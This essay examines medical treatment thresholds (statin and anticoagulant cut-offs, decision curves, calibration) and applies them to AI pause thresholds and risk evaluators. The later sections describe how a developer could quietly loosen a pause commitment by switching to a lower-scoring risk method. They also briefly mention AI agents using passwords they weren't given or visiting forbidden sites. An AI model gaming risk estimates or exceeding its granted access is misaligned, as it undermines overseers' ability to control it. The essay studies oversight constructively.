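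NICE halved the statin threshold again in 2014, to 10 percent. In NICE's *Taking further steps to tackle the risk from heart attacks and strokes* (2014), Mark Baker, its director of clinical practice, cited the lower cost of statins and strong evidence that they help even people at low risk. By then about seven million people in the UK were taking statins, at a total cost of £150 million a year, or roughly £21 each.

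NICE's full guideline, *Lipid modification* (2014), contains the calculations. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health, and it applied a limit of £20,000 per QALY. For a person with a 10 percent risk, a daily 20 mg dose of atorvastatin cost £4,125 per QALY compared with no treatment. Atorvastatin was worth its extra cost over a weaker statin when the risk was above 6.8 percent, and the weaker statin was worth its cost at any realistic risk. On these figures, NICE could have offered a statin to nearly everyone.

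The panel chose 10 percent anyway. It thought that side effects might be more common in everyday practice than in trials, and it was unsure how well statins worked and how accurate the QRISK2 equation was. More side effects would raise *c*, which is a good reason for a higher threshold. The other two reasons are weaker, because statins could work better or worse than expected, and the equation could overestimate or underestimate risk. The panel left a margin in favor of not treating, and so implicitly judged needless treatment to be worse than the calculation assumed.

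A single cut-off also hides large differences by age. In a 2005 economic evaluation that NICE reviewed, statins were cost-effective for people aged 65 or under at every risk level tested, down to 10 percent. The threshold was 22 percent for men and 17 percent for women at age 75, and 31 and 22 percent at age 85. The panel considered the opposite approach, offering statins to everyone above a certain age, but rejected it partly because the age limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

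In NICE's next revision, *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), the evidence again showed that statins were cost-effective below a 10 percent risk. The committee kept the threshold at 10 percent because many people above it were not taking statins, and it expected to prevent more disease by reaching them than by lowering the threshold. Audit data showed that only 60 percent of people with a risk of 20 percent or more had a prescription for a lipid-lowering drug. Although it kept the threshold, the committee let doctors prescribe a statin to patients below 10 percent who wanted one. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported NICE's estimate that if 1,000 people with a 5 percent risk take a statin, about 20 of them will avoid heart disease or a stroke.

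### The United States: a lower number on an inflated scale

The 2001 American guideline, ATP III, based drug treatment on both risk and cholesterol. A person with several risk factors and a 10-year risk of at least 10 percent qualified for a drug if their LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries, was at least 130 mg/dL. The LDL threshold was 160 mg/dL if their 10-year risk was below 10 percent.

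In 2013 the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) based the decision to prescribe statins mainly on risk. They recommended statins for people aged 40 to 75 with a 10-year risk of at least 7.5 percent and an LDL between 70 and 189 (I.M. Matters, *New cardio guidelines change statin use, CVD risk assessment*, 2013). They considered a statin a reasonable option at a risk of 5 to 7.5 percent. The panel also introduced the pooled cohort equations, which estimate the risk of a heart attack, a stroke, or death from coronary disease or stroke (Chan, *ASCVD (Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease) 2013 Risk Calculator from AHA/ACC*, 2025). Because the equations include strokes, someone whose health had not changed would tend to score higher than on a scale that counted only coronary events, and would also face a lower cut-off.

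The 2013 panel did quantify one harm. It estimated that a moderate dose causes about 0.1 extra cases of diabetes per 100 people a year, and a high dose about 0.3. Suppose that a moderate dose prevents 35 percent of heart attacks and strokes and a high dose 45 percent, and that a case of diabetes is as bad as one of those events. The benefit then equals the harm at a ten-year risk of 2.9 percent (1/0.35) for the moderate dose and 6.7 percent (3/0.45) for the high dose. Most people would probably rate diabetes as less bad than a stroke, which would lower both figures. A cut-off of 7.5 percent is therefore easy to defend if diabetes is the only harm and the risk estimate is accurate.

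Not all doctors accepted the 7.5 percent threshold. Lambert (2014), in *ACC/AHA Release Updated Guideline on the Treatment of Blood Cholesterol*, lists two opposing editorials, one of which called it wrong to recommend statins at that level of risk. The ACC's summary (ACC, 2014) describes the risk estimate as the starting point for a discussion between doctor and patient, which should also cover side effects and the patient's preferences.

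The 2018 guideline kept the equations and the cut-offs but added more advice for people at intermediate risk. A family history of early heart disease could be a reason to prescribe a statin, and a scan that found no calcium in the coronary arteries could be a reason not to. The scan is for patients whose risk falls between the testing and test-treatment thresholds.

### The pooled cohort equations and PREVENT

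Within days of the 2013 guideline, Paul Ridker and Nancy Cook of Harvard checked the equations against three large studies and found that the predicted risks were 75 to 150 percent too high. Defenders of the equations replied that the people in those studies were unusually healthy. In 2014, Paul Muntner and colleagues tested the equations on a broader sample of Americans. The predictions closely matched outcomes in people with a predicted risk below 7.5 percent, but were about a quarter too high in people with a predicted risk above 10 percent.

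One likely cause is that the equations relied on data from people recruited decades earlier, when heart disease was more common. British death rates from cardiovascular disease, for instance, have more than halved since their peak in the 1970s and 1980s, so an equation that was accurate for earlier patients can overstate the risk for later ones.

The AHA's newer equations, PREVENT, use more recent data. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a digest of the latest guideline, reports that PREVENT's risk estimates are about 40 to 50 percent lower than those of the pooled cohort equations. Consultant360's *Guideline Update* instead says the older models overestimated risk by 40 to 50 percent, which understates the error. If PREVENT is right, the older estimates were about 67 to 100 percent too high.

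James Diao and colleagues calculated in *JAMA* in 2024 that keeping the old cut-off with the new equations would reduce the number of Americans taking statins or advised to take them by 14.3 million. This drop would happen without anyone deciding that statins were less useful or more dangerous. Over ten years, the changes in treatment could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes.

The 2026 panel lowered both cut-offs. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should now recommend drug treatment from a 10-year risk of 5 percent and can reasonably offer it from 3 percent. If PREVENT's estimates are 40 to 50 percent lower than the old calculator's, the old 7.5 percent is equivalent to 3.75 to 4.5 percent on PREVENT, and the old 5 percent to 2.5 to 3 percent. The optional cut-off therefore stayed about where it was, while the main one now requires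 a slightly higher risk. Guideline Central confirms that similar numbers of Americans would consider a statin under the old 5 percent and the new 3 percent.

The digest gives a second reason for 3 percent. In trials on people without heart disease, the benefits of statins exceeded their potential harms once the 10-year rate of events reached about that level. EBSCO's *Top takeaways updated ACC/AHA guideline* adds that this result comes from a large meta-analysis of existing trials, and that there were no new ones. The comparison of benefit with harm is a stronger reason than matching the old number of patients, because it could have produced any threshold, while matching preserves the old policy and any mistake in it.

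The panel changed the policy much more by adding a longer time horizon. Doctors can now reasonably offer a statin to people aged 30 to 59 whose 10-year risk is below 3 percent if their 30-year risk is at least 10 percent. At a constant hazard, 10 percent over 30 years is about 3.5 percent per decade. Because risk rises with age, many people with a low risk in the first decade will meet the 30-year threshold. ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a survey-based study that found nearly 25 million more American adults are eligible under the new guideline than under the old one. The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low 10-year risk and a raised 30-year risk.

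Khan and Eaton say the 30-year rule is meant to reduce a person's total exposure to harmful cholesterol over time. This medical argument also involves a value judgement about how many years of pills are worth taking to avoid a heart attack in one's seventies.

In 2023 Britain changed its risk equation from QRISK2 to QRISK3 but kept the 10 percent cut-off. QRISK3 includes several risk factors that QRISK2 leaves out, such as steroid treatment, migraine and severe mental illness. The change alone could therefore move a patient on steroids from below 10 percent to above it. NICE stated that QRISK2 may underestimate the risk for such patients and that the 10 percent cut-off applies to both equations.

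### Counting the harms

In December 2018, Henock Yebyo and two colleagues at the University of Zurich published a much higher set of thresholds in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They combined trial results on statins' benefits and harms with a survey of how bad people thought each outcome was, and allowed for the chance that a patient would die of something else first. They then looked for the 10-year risk at which a low or moderate dose had at least a 60 percent probability of doing more good than harm.

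Statins became worthwhile for men at a risk of 14 percent at ages 40 to 44 and 21 percent at ages 70 to 75. Potts, in *Guideline recommended statin treatment thresholds*, gives 17 and 22 percent for women of the same ages. Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin were worthwhile at lower risks than simvastatin and pravastatin. AJMC's *New study adds to debate over statin use to prevent CVD* contrasts these results with the American cut-off of 7.5 percent and reports the researchers' view that guidelines account properly for the benefits but not for all the harms. If the pooled cohort equations overstated risk as much as PREVENT suggests, a patient who scored 7.5 percent had a true risk of about 4 percent, which makes the disagreement even wider.

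The study was accompanied by an editorial by Ilana Richman and Joseph Ross, whose title ended "raising the risk threshold". KevinMD's *When should you prescribe statins for older adults* (2020) was also sympathetic. Its author disliked using models to make clinical decisions but praised this one for using data to weigh benefits against harms. The author thought neither the ACC and AHA nor the US Preventive Services Task Force had done this. An official response collected by the Science Media Centre promised only a careful review of any significant new information on the safety of statins.

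The guideline panels have since moved their thresholds in the opposite direction. The disagreement is easier to judge after calculating how much harm from treatment each threshold implies. If a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, a threshold of 3 percent implies that treating 100 people for ten years does as much harm as 0.75 cardiovascular events, while a threshold of 14 to 22 percent implies as much harm as 3.5 to 5.5 events.

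Given NICE's later evidence, the larger figure is hard to explain by the best-known side effects alone. About 16 percent of people on strong statins report muscle pain, but the drug probably causes only around 1 in 12 of those cases, or 1.3 per 100 people. Even if each of these cases and one extra case of diabetes per 100 people were as bad as a stroke, the total would be 2.3 events per 100, which gives a threshold of about 9 percent. The Zurich thresholds must therefore depend on other harms too. *Should statin guidelines consider patient preferences*, a related survey, lists cancer and liver and kidney problems among the harms that trials have reported. The evidence that statins cause cancer is poor, since large meta-analyses have found no increase.

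Still, the Zurich group was right to include the harms in the calculation, where other people can dispute them. *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention* (Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues, 2020) later repeated the calculation for 186 countries, because rates of side effects and of death from other causes vary between them. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV* (2025) used a similar method and found an average threshold of 13.8 percent. Some healthy people would also want a real benefit before taking a pill every day, even one with no side effects. That preference belongs in *c* too, and it would raise the threshold only for those people.

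### Who chose the cut-offs

*2013 ACC/AHA guideline on the treatment of blood cholesterol* (Stone, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) lists 16 authors, and the ACC's and AHA's own governing bodies approved it. Jeanne Lenzer reported in the *BMJ* that most of the panel had current or recent ties to drug companies. Critics raised the same concern about the British panel in 2014. Pulse's *Using statins to lower CV risk* dismissed the concern because none of the panel's positive recommendations were for branded drugs still under patent.

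This is a fair defence of the 10 percent cut-off, because a company earns little from a generic pill that costs the NHS £21 a year. The defence is weaker for the 2026 American guideline, which also brought back cholesterol targets and suggests newer drugs for patients who miss them. Some of those drugs are expensive and still under patent. HCPLive (2026) interviewed two of the guideline's authors. One had nothing to disclose, and the other disclosed ties to 14 companies, including makers of the newer drugs. Those ties matter more for the targets than for the risk threshold for starting a cheap statin.

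Besides money, having helped build a risk estimator could bias a panel member. Donald Lloyd-Jones helped develop both the pooled cohort equations and PREVENT, and was an author of the 2013 and 2026 guidelines. A panel benefits from having someone who understands how the old scale relates to the new one. But people who build an estimator may be slow to see its faults, so a panel should include members who did not work on it.

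### A safer blood thinner

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding.

Eckman, Singer and colleagues (2010), in *Moving the Tipping Point*, calculated the stroke risk above which patients should take an anticoagulant. They used a Markov model, a simulation in which patients move between states of health with set probabilities. For their typical patient, a 69-year-old man, warfarin, the standard drug at the time, was the best choice above a risk of 1.7 percent a year. When they replaced warfarin with a hypothetical safer drug based on the trial results for dabigatran, the threshold fell to 0.9 percent. The safer drug therefore made treatment worthwhile for patients with a risk between the two figures, even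 though their risk had not changed.

The study also shows that a new risk estimate can change who should be treated even when the threshold stays the same. Doctors scored patients on the CHADS₂ scale, which gives points for heart failure, high blood pressure, age, diabetes and a previous stroke. Using stroke rates from the patients on whom the scale was developed, even people with a score of 0 were above the 1.7 percent threshold and should take warfarin. Using newer, lower rates, only people with a score of 2 or more should take it. Keeping the threshold and treating fewer people was right in this case because 1.7 percent referred to the actual rate of strokes. ACP Internist's *Benefit of anticoagulation for stroke prevention may vary in patients with afib* (2018) describes a later analysis of 33,434 older adults, in which researchers tested several published stroke rates and concluded that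 guidelines may not adequately reflect the uncertainty in these scores.

Winstén, Langén and colleagues (2025) updated the calculation in *Estimating the Stroke Risk Threshold for Initiating Non-Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulation* and put the threshold at a stroke risk of 0.65 percent a year. They point out that Eckman and colleagues had to rely mainly on data from warfarin patients, had trial results for only one of the newer drugs, and ignored that people at higher risk of stroke also bleed and die more often.

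They also let the drug's effectiveness vary with the patient's risk. Trials suggest that the newer drugs prevent 68 percent of strokes in patients with a stroke risk of 6 percent a year, but only 32 percent in patients with a risk of about 1 percent. Applying the high-risk figure to everyone would have overstated the drugs' benefit at low risk and set the threshold too low.

Small errors near the threshold do little harm, because treating and not treating are almost equally good there. Over 20 years, treating a patient whose risk is 0.4 percent loses 0.01 QALYs, or about four days in full health. Failing to treat one whose risk is 2 percent loses 0.53 QALYs, or more than six months.

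When the researchers allowed for uncertainty about the drugs' effects, about half of their simulations favoured treatment at risks between 0.5 and 0.9 percent. More than 90 percent of the simulations favoured it only when the risk was above 2.6 percent. A doctor who insisted on being 90 percent sure that treatment was better would therefore use a threshold four times as high and withhold the drug from many patients who could expect to benefit.

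### What would move a threshold for pausing AI

A pause could become cheaper, as statins did. If a pause removes half the risk, cutting its cost from 1 to 0.25 percent of the loss from a catastrophe lowers the threshold from 2 to 0.5 percent. A company with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe should then pause, even though its models are no more dangerous than before. It could reduce the cost by scheduling pauses between training runs, when less work is under way, or by warning customers in advance that a release may slip. A list of safety experiments that researchers could start on the first day would also help, by making the pause more effective. These preparations are worthwhile before anyone agrees on the size of the risk.

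Statins became cheaper once their patents expired, but delaying better AI may do more harm as people rely on AI for more medical research and other work. A threshold calculated in 2026 could therefore be too low or too high two years later. The company should publish its estimates of *c* and *r* along with the threshold, so that outsiders can check whether a later change follows from them. NICE published its model, so anyone can see that its 10 percent threshold was above the level the model supported.

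Demanding near-certainty that a pause will help raises the threshold for pausing, just as it does for prescribing anticoagulants. An executive who will pause only when 90 percent sure that pausing is better than continuing may be using a threshold several times higher than the one the company calculated. The difference could be larger than it is for anticoagulants because the evidence about a pause is far weaker.

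Suppose a company has promised to pause above a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, and its evaluators estimate the risk from its next model at 4 percent. They then adopt a new method whose estimates are 45 percent lower, so the same model's estimated risk falls to 2.2 percent and training continues. The company has technically kept its promise, but its policy is now much looser and it never had to announce a change. To prevent this, it could apply both methods to the same earlier models, publish the results, and say what the old cut-off would be on the new scale.

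The company should convert the 3 percent threshold if it chose that number because it led to sensible decisions under the old method. If the company instead derived the number from the benefits and drawbacks of a pause, the number refers to the true risk, and the company should keep it and accept what the better method implies. Cardiologists could find out which equation was more accurate by counting heart attacks. An AI company has no catastrophes to count, so it may be unable to tell a more accurate method from one that just gives lower numbers.

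For this reason, the AI developer should not choose the method alone. A drug maker gains when a panel lowers the cut-off for its product, whereas an AI developer gains when the cut-off for pausing is high or the estimated risk is low. A developer that sets the cut-off and produces the estimate has two ways to avoid a pause. Outside evaluators with no stake in the release could at least decide when to replace the method and publish the old and new estimates side by side.

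## Decision curves in prostate cancer: what a wrong risk estimate costs

A doctor can use a treatment threshold to decide whether to treat a patient with a given risk, but the estimate of that risk may be wrong. It usually comes from a prediction model, and if the model's estimates are too low or too high, some patients end up on the wrong side of the threshold. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a way to measure how much those errors matter to the people who act on the estimates.

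They tried the method on a decision in prostate cancer surgery, which Talluri and Shete (2016) describe in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*. The cancer sometimes invades the seminal vesicles, two small glands next to the prostate. A pathologist can confirm this only by examining tissue after the operation, so the surgeon has to decide beforehand whether to remove the glands. If they contain cancer and the surgeon leaves them in, the cancer may come back. If they are healthy and the surgeon removes them, the patient may permanently lose some bladder control. A model can estimate the probability of invasion from the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood and the Gleason score, which grades how abnormal the tumor looks.

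Suppose a surgeon treats *n* patients and removes the glands whenever the estimate reaches a threshold *p*ₜ. A true positive (TP) is a patient whose removed glands contained cancer, and a false positive (FP) is one whose removed glands were healthy. Compared with never removing the glands, each true positive gains B and each false positive loses H, so the total gain is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by *n* gives the average per patient, and dividing by B expresses it in true positives. Because the treatment threshold is H/(B + H), the ratio H/B equals *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ), the odds of the threshold. The result is the net benefit:

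Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ).

The surgeon never has to assign a utility to incontinence or recurrence, because choosing a threshold already weighs one against the other. At a threshold of 5 percent the odds are 1 to 19, so 19 unnecessary operations do as much harm as one necessary operation does good. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) explain in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that someone who treats at 5 percent thinks an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Similarly, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Tsalatsanis and colleagues derived the same formula by comparing the average regret each strategy would cause.

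### Comparing a model with a blanket rule

A model is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both treating nobody and treating everybody, which doctors could do without it. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. If a share π of patients has the disease, treating everybody has a net benefit of (π − *p*ₜ)/(1 − *p*ₜ) at threshold *p*ₜ, which is positive when the threshold is below π and negative when it is above. So the model has to beat treating everybody at thresholds below π and treating nobody at thresholds above it.

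A reasonably good test can still score lower than biopsying everyone. In a worked example from *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, doctors currently biopsy every man with a raised PSA level that has no obvious harmless cause, and 25 in 100 of these men have high-grade cancer. A new marker would send only 72 of the 100 to biopsy, 22 with the cancer and 50 without. It would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three cancers. Suppose finding a cancer matters nine times as much as avoiding a needless biopsy, which corresponds to a threshold of 10 percent. Biopsying everyone then scores 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per 100 men. The marker scores 22 − 50/9, or 16.4, because the 25 spared biopsies are worth 2.8 cancers, slightly less than the three it misses.

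A doctor with a threshold of 12.5 percent would consider missing one cancer as bad as doing seven unnecessary biopsies. The biopsies avoided by using the marker would then count as much as 3.6 missed cancers, so using the marker would be the better choice.

A decision curve repeats this calculation at every reasonable threshold and plots net benefit against the threshold. "Treat none" is a flat line at zero. "Treat all" starts at π at a threshold of zero and falls, crossing zero where the threshold equals π. Each model has its own line. A doctor finds their own threshold on the horizontal axis and follows the strategy with the highest net benefit there.

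Doctors can use this method without first agreeing on a threshold. If a model's line is highest everywhere from 10 to 40 percent, everyone whose threshold falls in that range should use it, even if they disagree about how bad a needless operation is. When the lines of two models cross inside the range, the choice depends on whose values count. Talluri and Shete suggest estimating doctors' thresholds from which patients had the glands removed and how high those patients' estimated risks were. They then weight the curve by how common each threshold is. In simulations where one model was slightly better, their method detected the difference 53 percent of the time, against 31 percent for the standard comparison.

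It would be interesting to try the same method on AI companies, which may use different thresholds from the ones they publish. But the simulations used 10,000 patients each, and no company has made nearly that many release decisions.

### Ranking and calibration

A prediction model can be good in two largely separate ways. One is discrimination, the ability to give higher risk estimates to patients who have the disease than to those who don't. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* describes the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), as the probability that a random patient with the event gets a higher estimate than a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

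Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a model gives 100 patients a 10 percent risk each, about ten of them should have the disease. Dividing every estimate by ten would not change how the model ranks patients, so its AUC would stay the same, but its calibration would be very poor.

An AI evaluator's risk estimates are a better guide to decisions when they match the actual rate of danger at each stated level of risk, which statisticians call moderate calibration. Matching the overall rate isn't enough, because an evaluator could do that by overrating half of the plans and underrating the other half. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, argue that moderate calibration guarantees "non-harmful" decisions, meaning decisions no worse than those from either blanket rule. An evaluator who assigns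 every plan a 2 percent risk, when 2 percent of plans are dangerous, meets this standard, but the estimates are useless for telling dangerous plans from safe ones.

The requirement is weaker still for a single decision rule. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* includes a proof that, if a model ranks patients correctly by risk, its net benefit is highest if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. A company that pauses at 1 percent needs to know which plans carry a risk above 1 percent. Its evaluators don't need to tell a 20 percent risk from a 60 percent risk, because the company would pause in both cases.

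### What overestimates and underestimates cost

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated what happens when a model ranks patients fairly well but underestimates or overestimates their risks. In their main scenario, 20 percent of patients have the event and the AUC is 0.76. They generated 500,000 patients with a single predictor, calculated each patient's true risk, and then shifted all the estimates in the same direction, which left the patients' ranking unchanged. The larger of the two shifts they reported multiplies or divides everyone's odds by about 2.7, so a patient whose true risk is 20 percent gets an estimate of 40 percent from the overestimating model and 8 percent from the underestimating one.

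They presented the results as curves, but their set-up also lets us calculate the net benefit at any threshold. The table gives it for two thresholds, one below the event rate and one above it.

| Strategy | Threshold 10 percent | Threshold 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.126 | 0.026 |
| Underestimating model | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| Overestimating model | 0.117 | −0.029 |
| Treat all | 0.111 | −0.333 |
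| Treat none | 0 | 0 |

At the 10 percent threshold, doctors who used the model that underestimated risk would do worse than doctors who treated everybody. At 40 percent, doctors who used the model that overestimated risk would do worse than doctors who treated nobody. Van Calster and Vickers found throughout that underestimating risk could make a model harmful when the threshold was below the event rate, and that overestimating risk could do so when the threshold was above it.

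A shifted risk estimate has the same effect as a shifted threshold. If a doctor means to treat at 10 percent but uses a model that understates the odds by a factor of 2.7, only patients whose true risk is above 23 percent get treated. The untreated group includes many patients with risks of 12, 15 or 20 percent, and 11 percent of the group has the disease. Because that is above the doctor's 10 percent threshold, treating the whole group would have been better than trusting the model.

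In *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) turns this into two checks that need no curve. A model beats treating everybody only if the event rate among the patients it clears is below the threshold, and it beats treating nobody only if the rate among those it flags is above the threshold. The biopsy marker fails the first check at the 10 percent threshold, because 3 of the 28 men it clears (10.7 percent) have cancer. In the simulation, the overestimating model fails the second check at a threshold of 40 percent, because only 36 percent of the patients it flags have the event.

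Van Calster and Vickers found that miscalibration reduced net benefit less when the model ranked patients better and when the threshold was close to the event rate. Estimates that were too extreme, with low risks put too low and high risks too high, could do harm whether the threshold was above or below the event rate. Estimates that were too close to the average also reduced net benefit, but never made a model worse than the better of the two blanket rules. An evaluator who is unsure of their judgement therefore does less damage by keeping estimates near the average than by spreading them widely, provided that the average is right.

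A very low threshold implies that missing the disease is very bad. If the disease is also common, a middling model can help only a little but can do a lot of harm. Assel and colleagues give figures for a threshold of 5 percent, again with an event rate of 20 percent and an AUC of about 0.75. Treating everybody has a net benefit of 0.1579, and a perfectly calibrated model has a net benefit of 0.1595, a gain equivalent to 1.6 more true positives per 1,000 patients. A model that underestimates the risks loses the equivalent of 9.6 true positives per 1,000, and one that severely underestimates them loses 66.

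They also show that the Brier score, a measure of accuracy commonly used in forecasting tournaments, can favour the wrong model. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The underestimating model has a better Brier score than the overestimating one (0.154 against 0.171) but a lower net benefit at a threshold of 10 percent (0.099 against 0.116). The Brier score does not account for the judgement that a missed disease is worse than a needless treatment.

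Real models go wrong in these ways. Van Calster and Vickers cite a validation of the Framingham score, as modified by NICE, on British patients. The score overestimated their risk of cardiovascular disease, and at thresholds of around 20 percent and higher, using it was worse than treating nobody. Britain's cut-off for statins at the time of NICE's 2006 guidance was 20 percent. Statins later turned out to be worth taking at much lower risks, so doctors who prescribed them on the basis of the score didn't necessarily harm anyone. The inflated estimates partly made up for a threshold that was too high, but only by luck, and a company that sets its pause threshold too high can't count on its evaluators to overestimate risk.

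Their case study shows how a model can fail when it is used on patients from somewhere else. Men with advanced testicular cancer often have lymph nodes removed after chemotherapy, but the operation does no good if the nodes contain only benign tissue. The researchers built a model to predict benign tissue from 150 patients at a Norwegian hospital, where 52 percent had it, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where 27 percent did. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, which still looks decent. But the estimates were far too extreme for the Indiana patients, and the model was worse than one of the blanket rules at thresholds up to 15 percent and again between 65 and 90 percent. After the researchers recalibrated it with the Indiana data, it was no longer worse than either rule.

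Recalibration is often easy when outcome data are available. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can cause bulges in the heart's arteries. The researchers had trained it on data with extra copies of the rare bad outcomes, which made its estimates about 18 times too high. They corrected the average by changing only the model's intercept, and the recalibrated model beat both blanket rules at thresholds from 1 to 28 percent.

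### A thousand invented development decisions

In an invented example, evaluators look at 1,000 plans to train or improve an AI model, made by many companies over many years. Twenty of the plans are dangerous. Each of these would lead to a serious accident that people survive and can investigate, and a pause would prevent it. The companies think a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless pause, so their threshold for pausing is a 1 percent risk, and each false alarm counts 1/99 as much as a correct one.

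Since 2 percent of the plans are dangerous and the threshold is 1 percent, a company with no further information should pause every time. Pausing every time scores 0.020 − 0.980/99, or 0.0101.

Three assessors offer to do better. They rank the plans in the same order, from most to least worrying, and differ only in the probabilities they assign. The first is well calibrated around the 1 percent threshold and puts 114 plans above it, of which 16 are dangerous and 98 are safe. The second underestimates the risks and puts only the top 28 plans above the threshold, while the third overestimates them and puts 920 above it.

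| Strategy | Dangerous plans paused (of 20) | Safe plans paused (of 980) | Correct verdicts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pause | 20 | 980 | 2.0 percent | 0.0101 |
| Never pause | 0 | 0 | 98.0 percent | 0 |
| Calibrated assessor | 16 | 98 | 89.8 percent | 0.0150 |
| Underestimating assessor | 8 | 20 | 96.8 percent | 0.0078 |
| Overestimating assessor | 20 | 900 | 10.0 percent | 0.0109 |

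The calibrated assessor is clearly worth hiring. Compared with always pausing, the companies miss 4 dangers but avoid 882 needless pauses, which at 99 to 1 are equivalent to about 9 missed dangers. The underestimating assessor is worse than no assessor, because the 12 missed dangers outweigh the benefit of avoiding 960 needless pauses. The net loss is equivalent to 2.3 missed dangers per 1,000 plans. Hoessly's check leads to the same conclusion, because 12 of the 972 plans this assessor clears are dangerous, or 1.2 percent, which is above the 1 percent threshold.

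The overestimating assessor is nearly useless but slightly better than nothing, since none of the 80 plans they clear is dangerous.

When dangers are rare, the share of correct verdicts is a poor guide to which assessor to hire. Someone who declared every plan safe would be right 98 percent of the time, and the underestimating assessor is right more often than the calibrated one. A long record of correctly calling plans safe is therefore very weak evidence of an assessor's skill.

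These scores don't apply to a company with different values. Suppose a company thinks a needless pause is as bad as a missed danger, which implies a threshold of 50 percent, and pauses all 114 plans on the calibrated assessor's list. It scores 0.016 − 0.098, or −0.082, and would do better never to pause. The score is negative because the company used a list drawn up for a 1 percent threshold, on which only 14 percent of the plans are dangerous, and not because the assessor made a mistake.

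The list is still useful to companies that disagree quite a lot about how bad a missed danger is. It beats both always pausing and never pausing at any threshold between 0.45 percent (the rate of danger among the plans the assessor cleared) and 14 percent (the rate among those flagged). A company that thinks a missed danger is 200 times as bad as a needless pause should therefore follow the list, and so should one that thinks it only ten times as bad. The underestimating assessor's shorter list would be the best of the three for a company whose threshold is between about 9 and 29 percent. In effect, that assessor has replaced the companies' threshold with a laxer one without their knowledge.

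If the companies knew how far off this assessor's numbers were, they could correct for the error by pausing at a lower stated probability. The ranking is sound, so pausing every plan down to the 114th on the same list would give the full 0.0150. A company needn't replace an evaluator who is wrong in a consistent direction, but it needs data on outcomes to find out which direction that is.

The example makes an important simplification because net benefit treats every false alarm as equally harmful. A single needless pause may delay a company by six weeks, but 980 consecutive pauses would amount to a ban on AI development. That could do far more harm than 980 separate delays, or less if the whole field stopped together and nobody lost ground to a rival. "Treat all" is a realistic policy for prostate biopsies but mainly a benchmark for AI.

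### No curve for extinction

A decision curve is calculated from the outcomes of many similar cases. In the invented example, five more misses would have made the calibrated assessor do worse than always pausing, so even 1,000 plans are too few for a reliable answer. One rule of thumb is to check calibration on at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without. If 2 percent of plans are dangerous, that requires 10,000 plans.

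Decision curves give a perverse answer for human extinction because every record that anyone can examine contains zero extinctions. Every strategy therefore has zero true positives, each pause counts as a false alarm, and never pausing gets the highest possible score at any threshold. An assessor who called every model safe would have a perfect record until an extinction occurred, when it would be too late to correct the mistake. So a record without extinctions can't show that estimates of extinction risk are calibrated, and a decision curve can't show which of two such estimates a company should act on.

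### Where AI does have outcomes to count

Decision curves can be used for smaller harms, because the cases are frequent and reasonably alike, and somebody can find out what happened. An AI company decides every day whether to block requests that might be part of a cyberattack or a fraud, and reviewers can check a sample of them. AI agents carry out huge numbers of tasks, and in some of them the agent uses a password it wasn't given or reaches a website it was told to avoid. Evaluators could estimate beforehand how likely each kind of agent, task and safeguard is to produce such a failure, and then compare the estimates with the logs.

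The way researchers select cases can distort a test of a risk model. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested a breast cancer model on samples that contained all the women who developed cancer but only some of those who didn't. In the full population, the number of cancers was 1.69 times what the model predicted. In the samples, that ratio appeared to be 18.38. Weighting each woman by the inverse of her chance of being in the sample brought it back to 1.68.

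Collections of AI incidents have the same defect, since people report failures but rarely report uneventful use. Suppose researchers checked the calibrated assessor from the invented example against all 20 dangerous plans and a random 80 of the safe ones. It would flag 16 of the dangerous plans and about 8 of the safe ones. Without weights, the net benefit would be 0.159 for the assessor and 0.192 for always pausing, so the companies would reject the only useful assessor. Counting each sampled safe plan as 12.25 plans corrects the ranking. To do this, researchers need to know how many uneventful cases they left out, a number that is missing from public incident lists but that company logs could supply.

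A block or a pause also hides the outcome. If a filter stops a request, nobody learns whether the user would have done any harm, and the company may record a false alarm as a success. Doctors have less of this problem with biopsies, because the biopsy shows whether the man had cancer. An AI company could get some similar evidence by letting a random share of flagged tasks run inside a sealed test environment with fake targets. For chatbot requests, it could ask reviewers who haven't seen the filter's decision to judge what the user intended.

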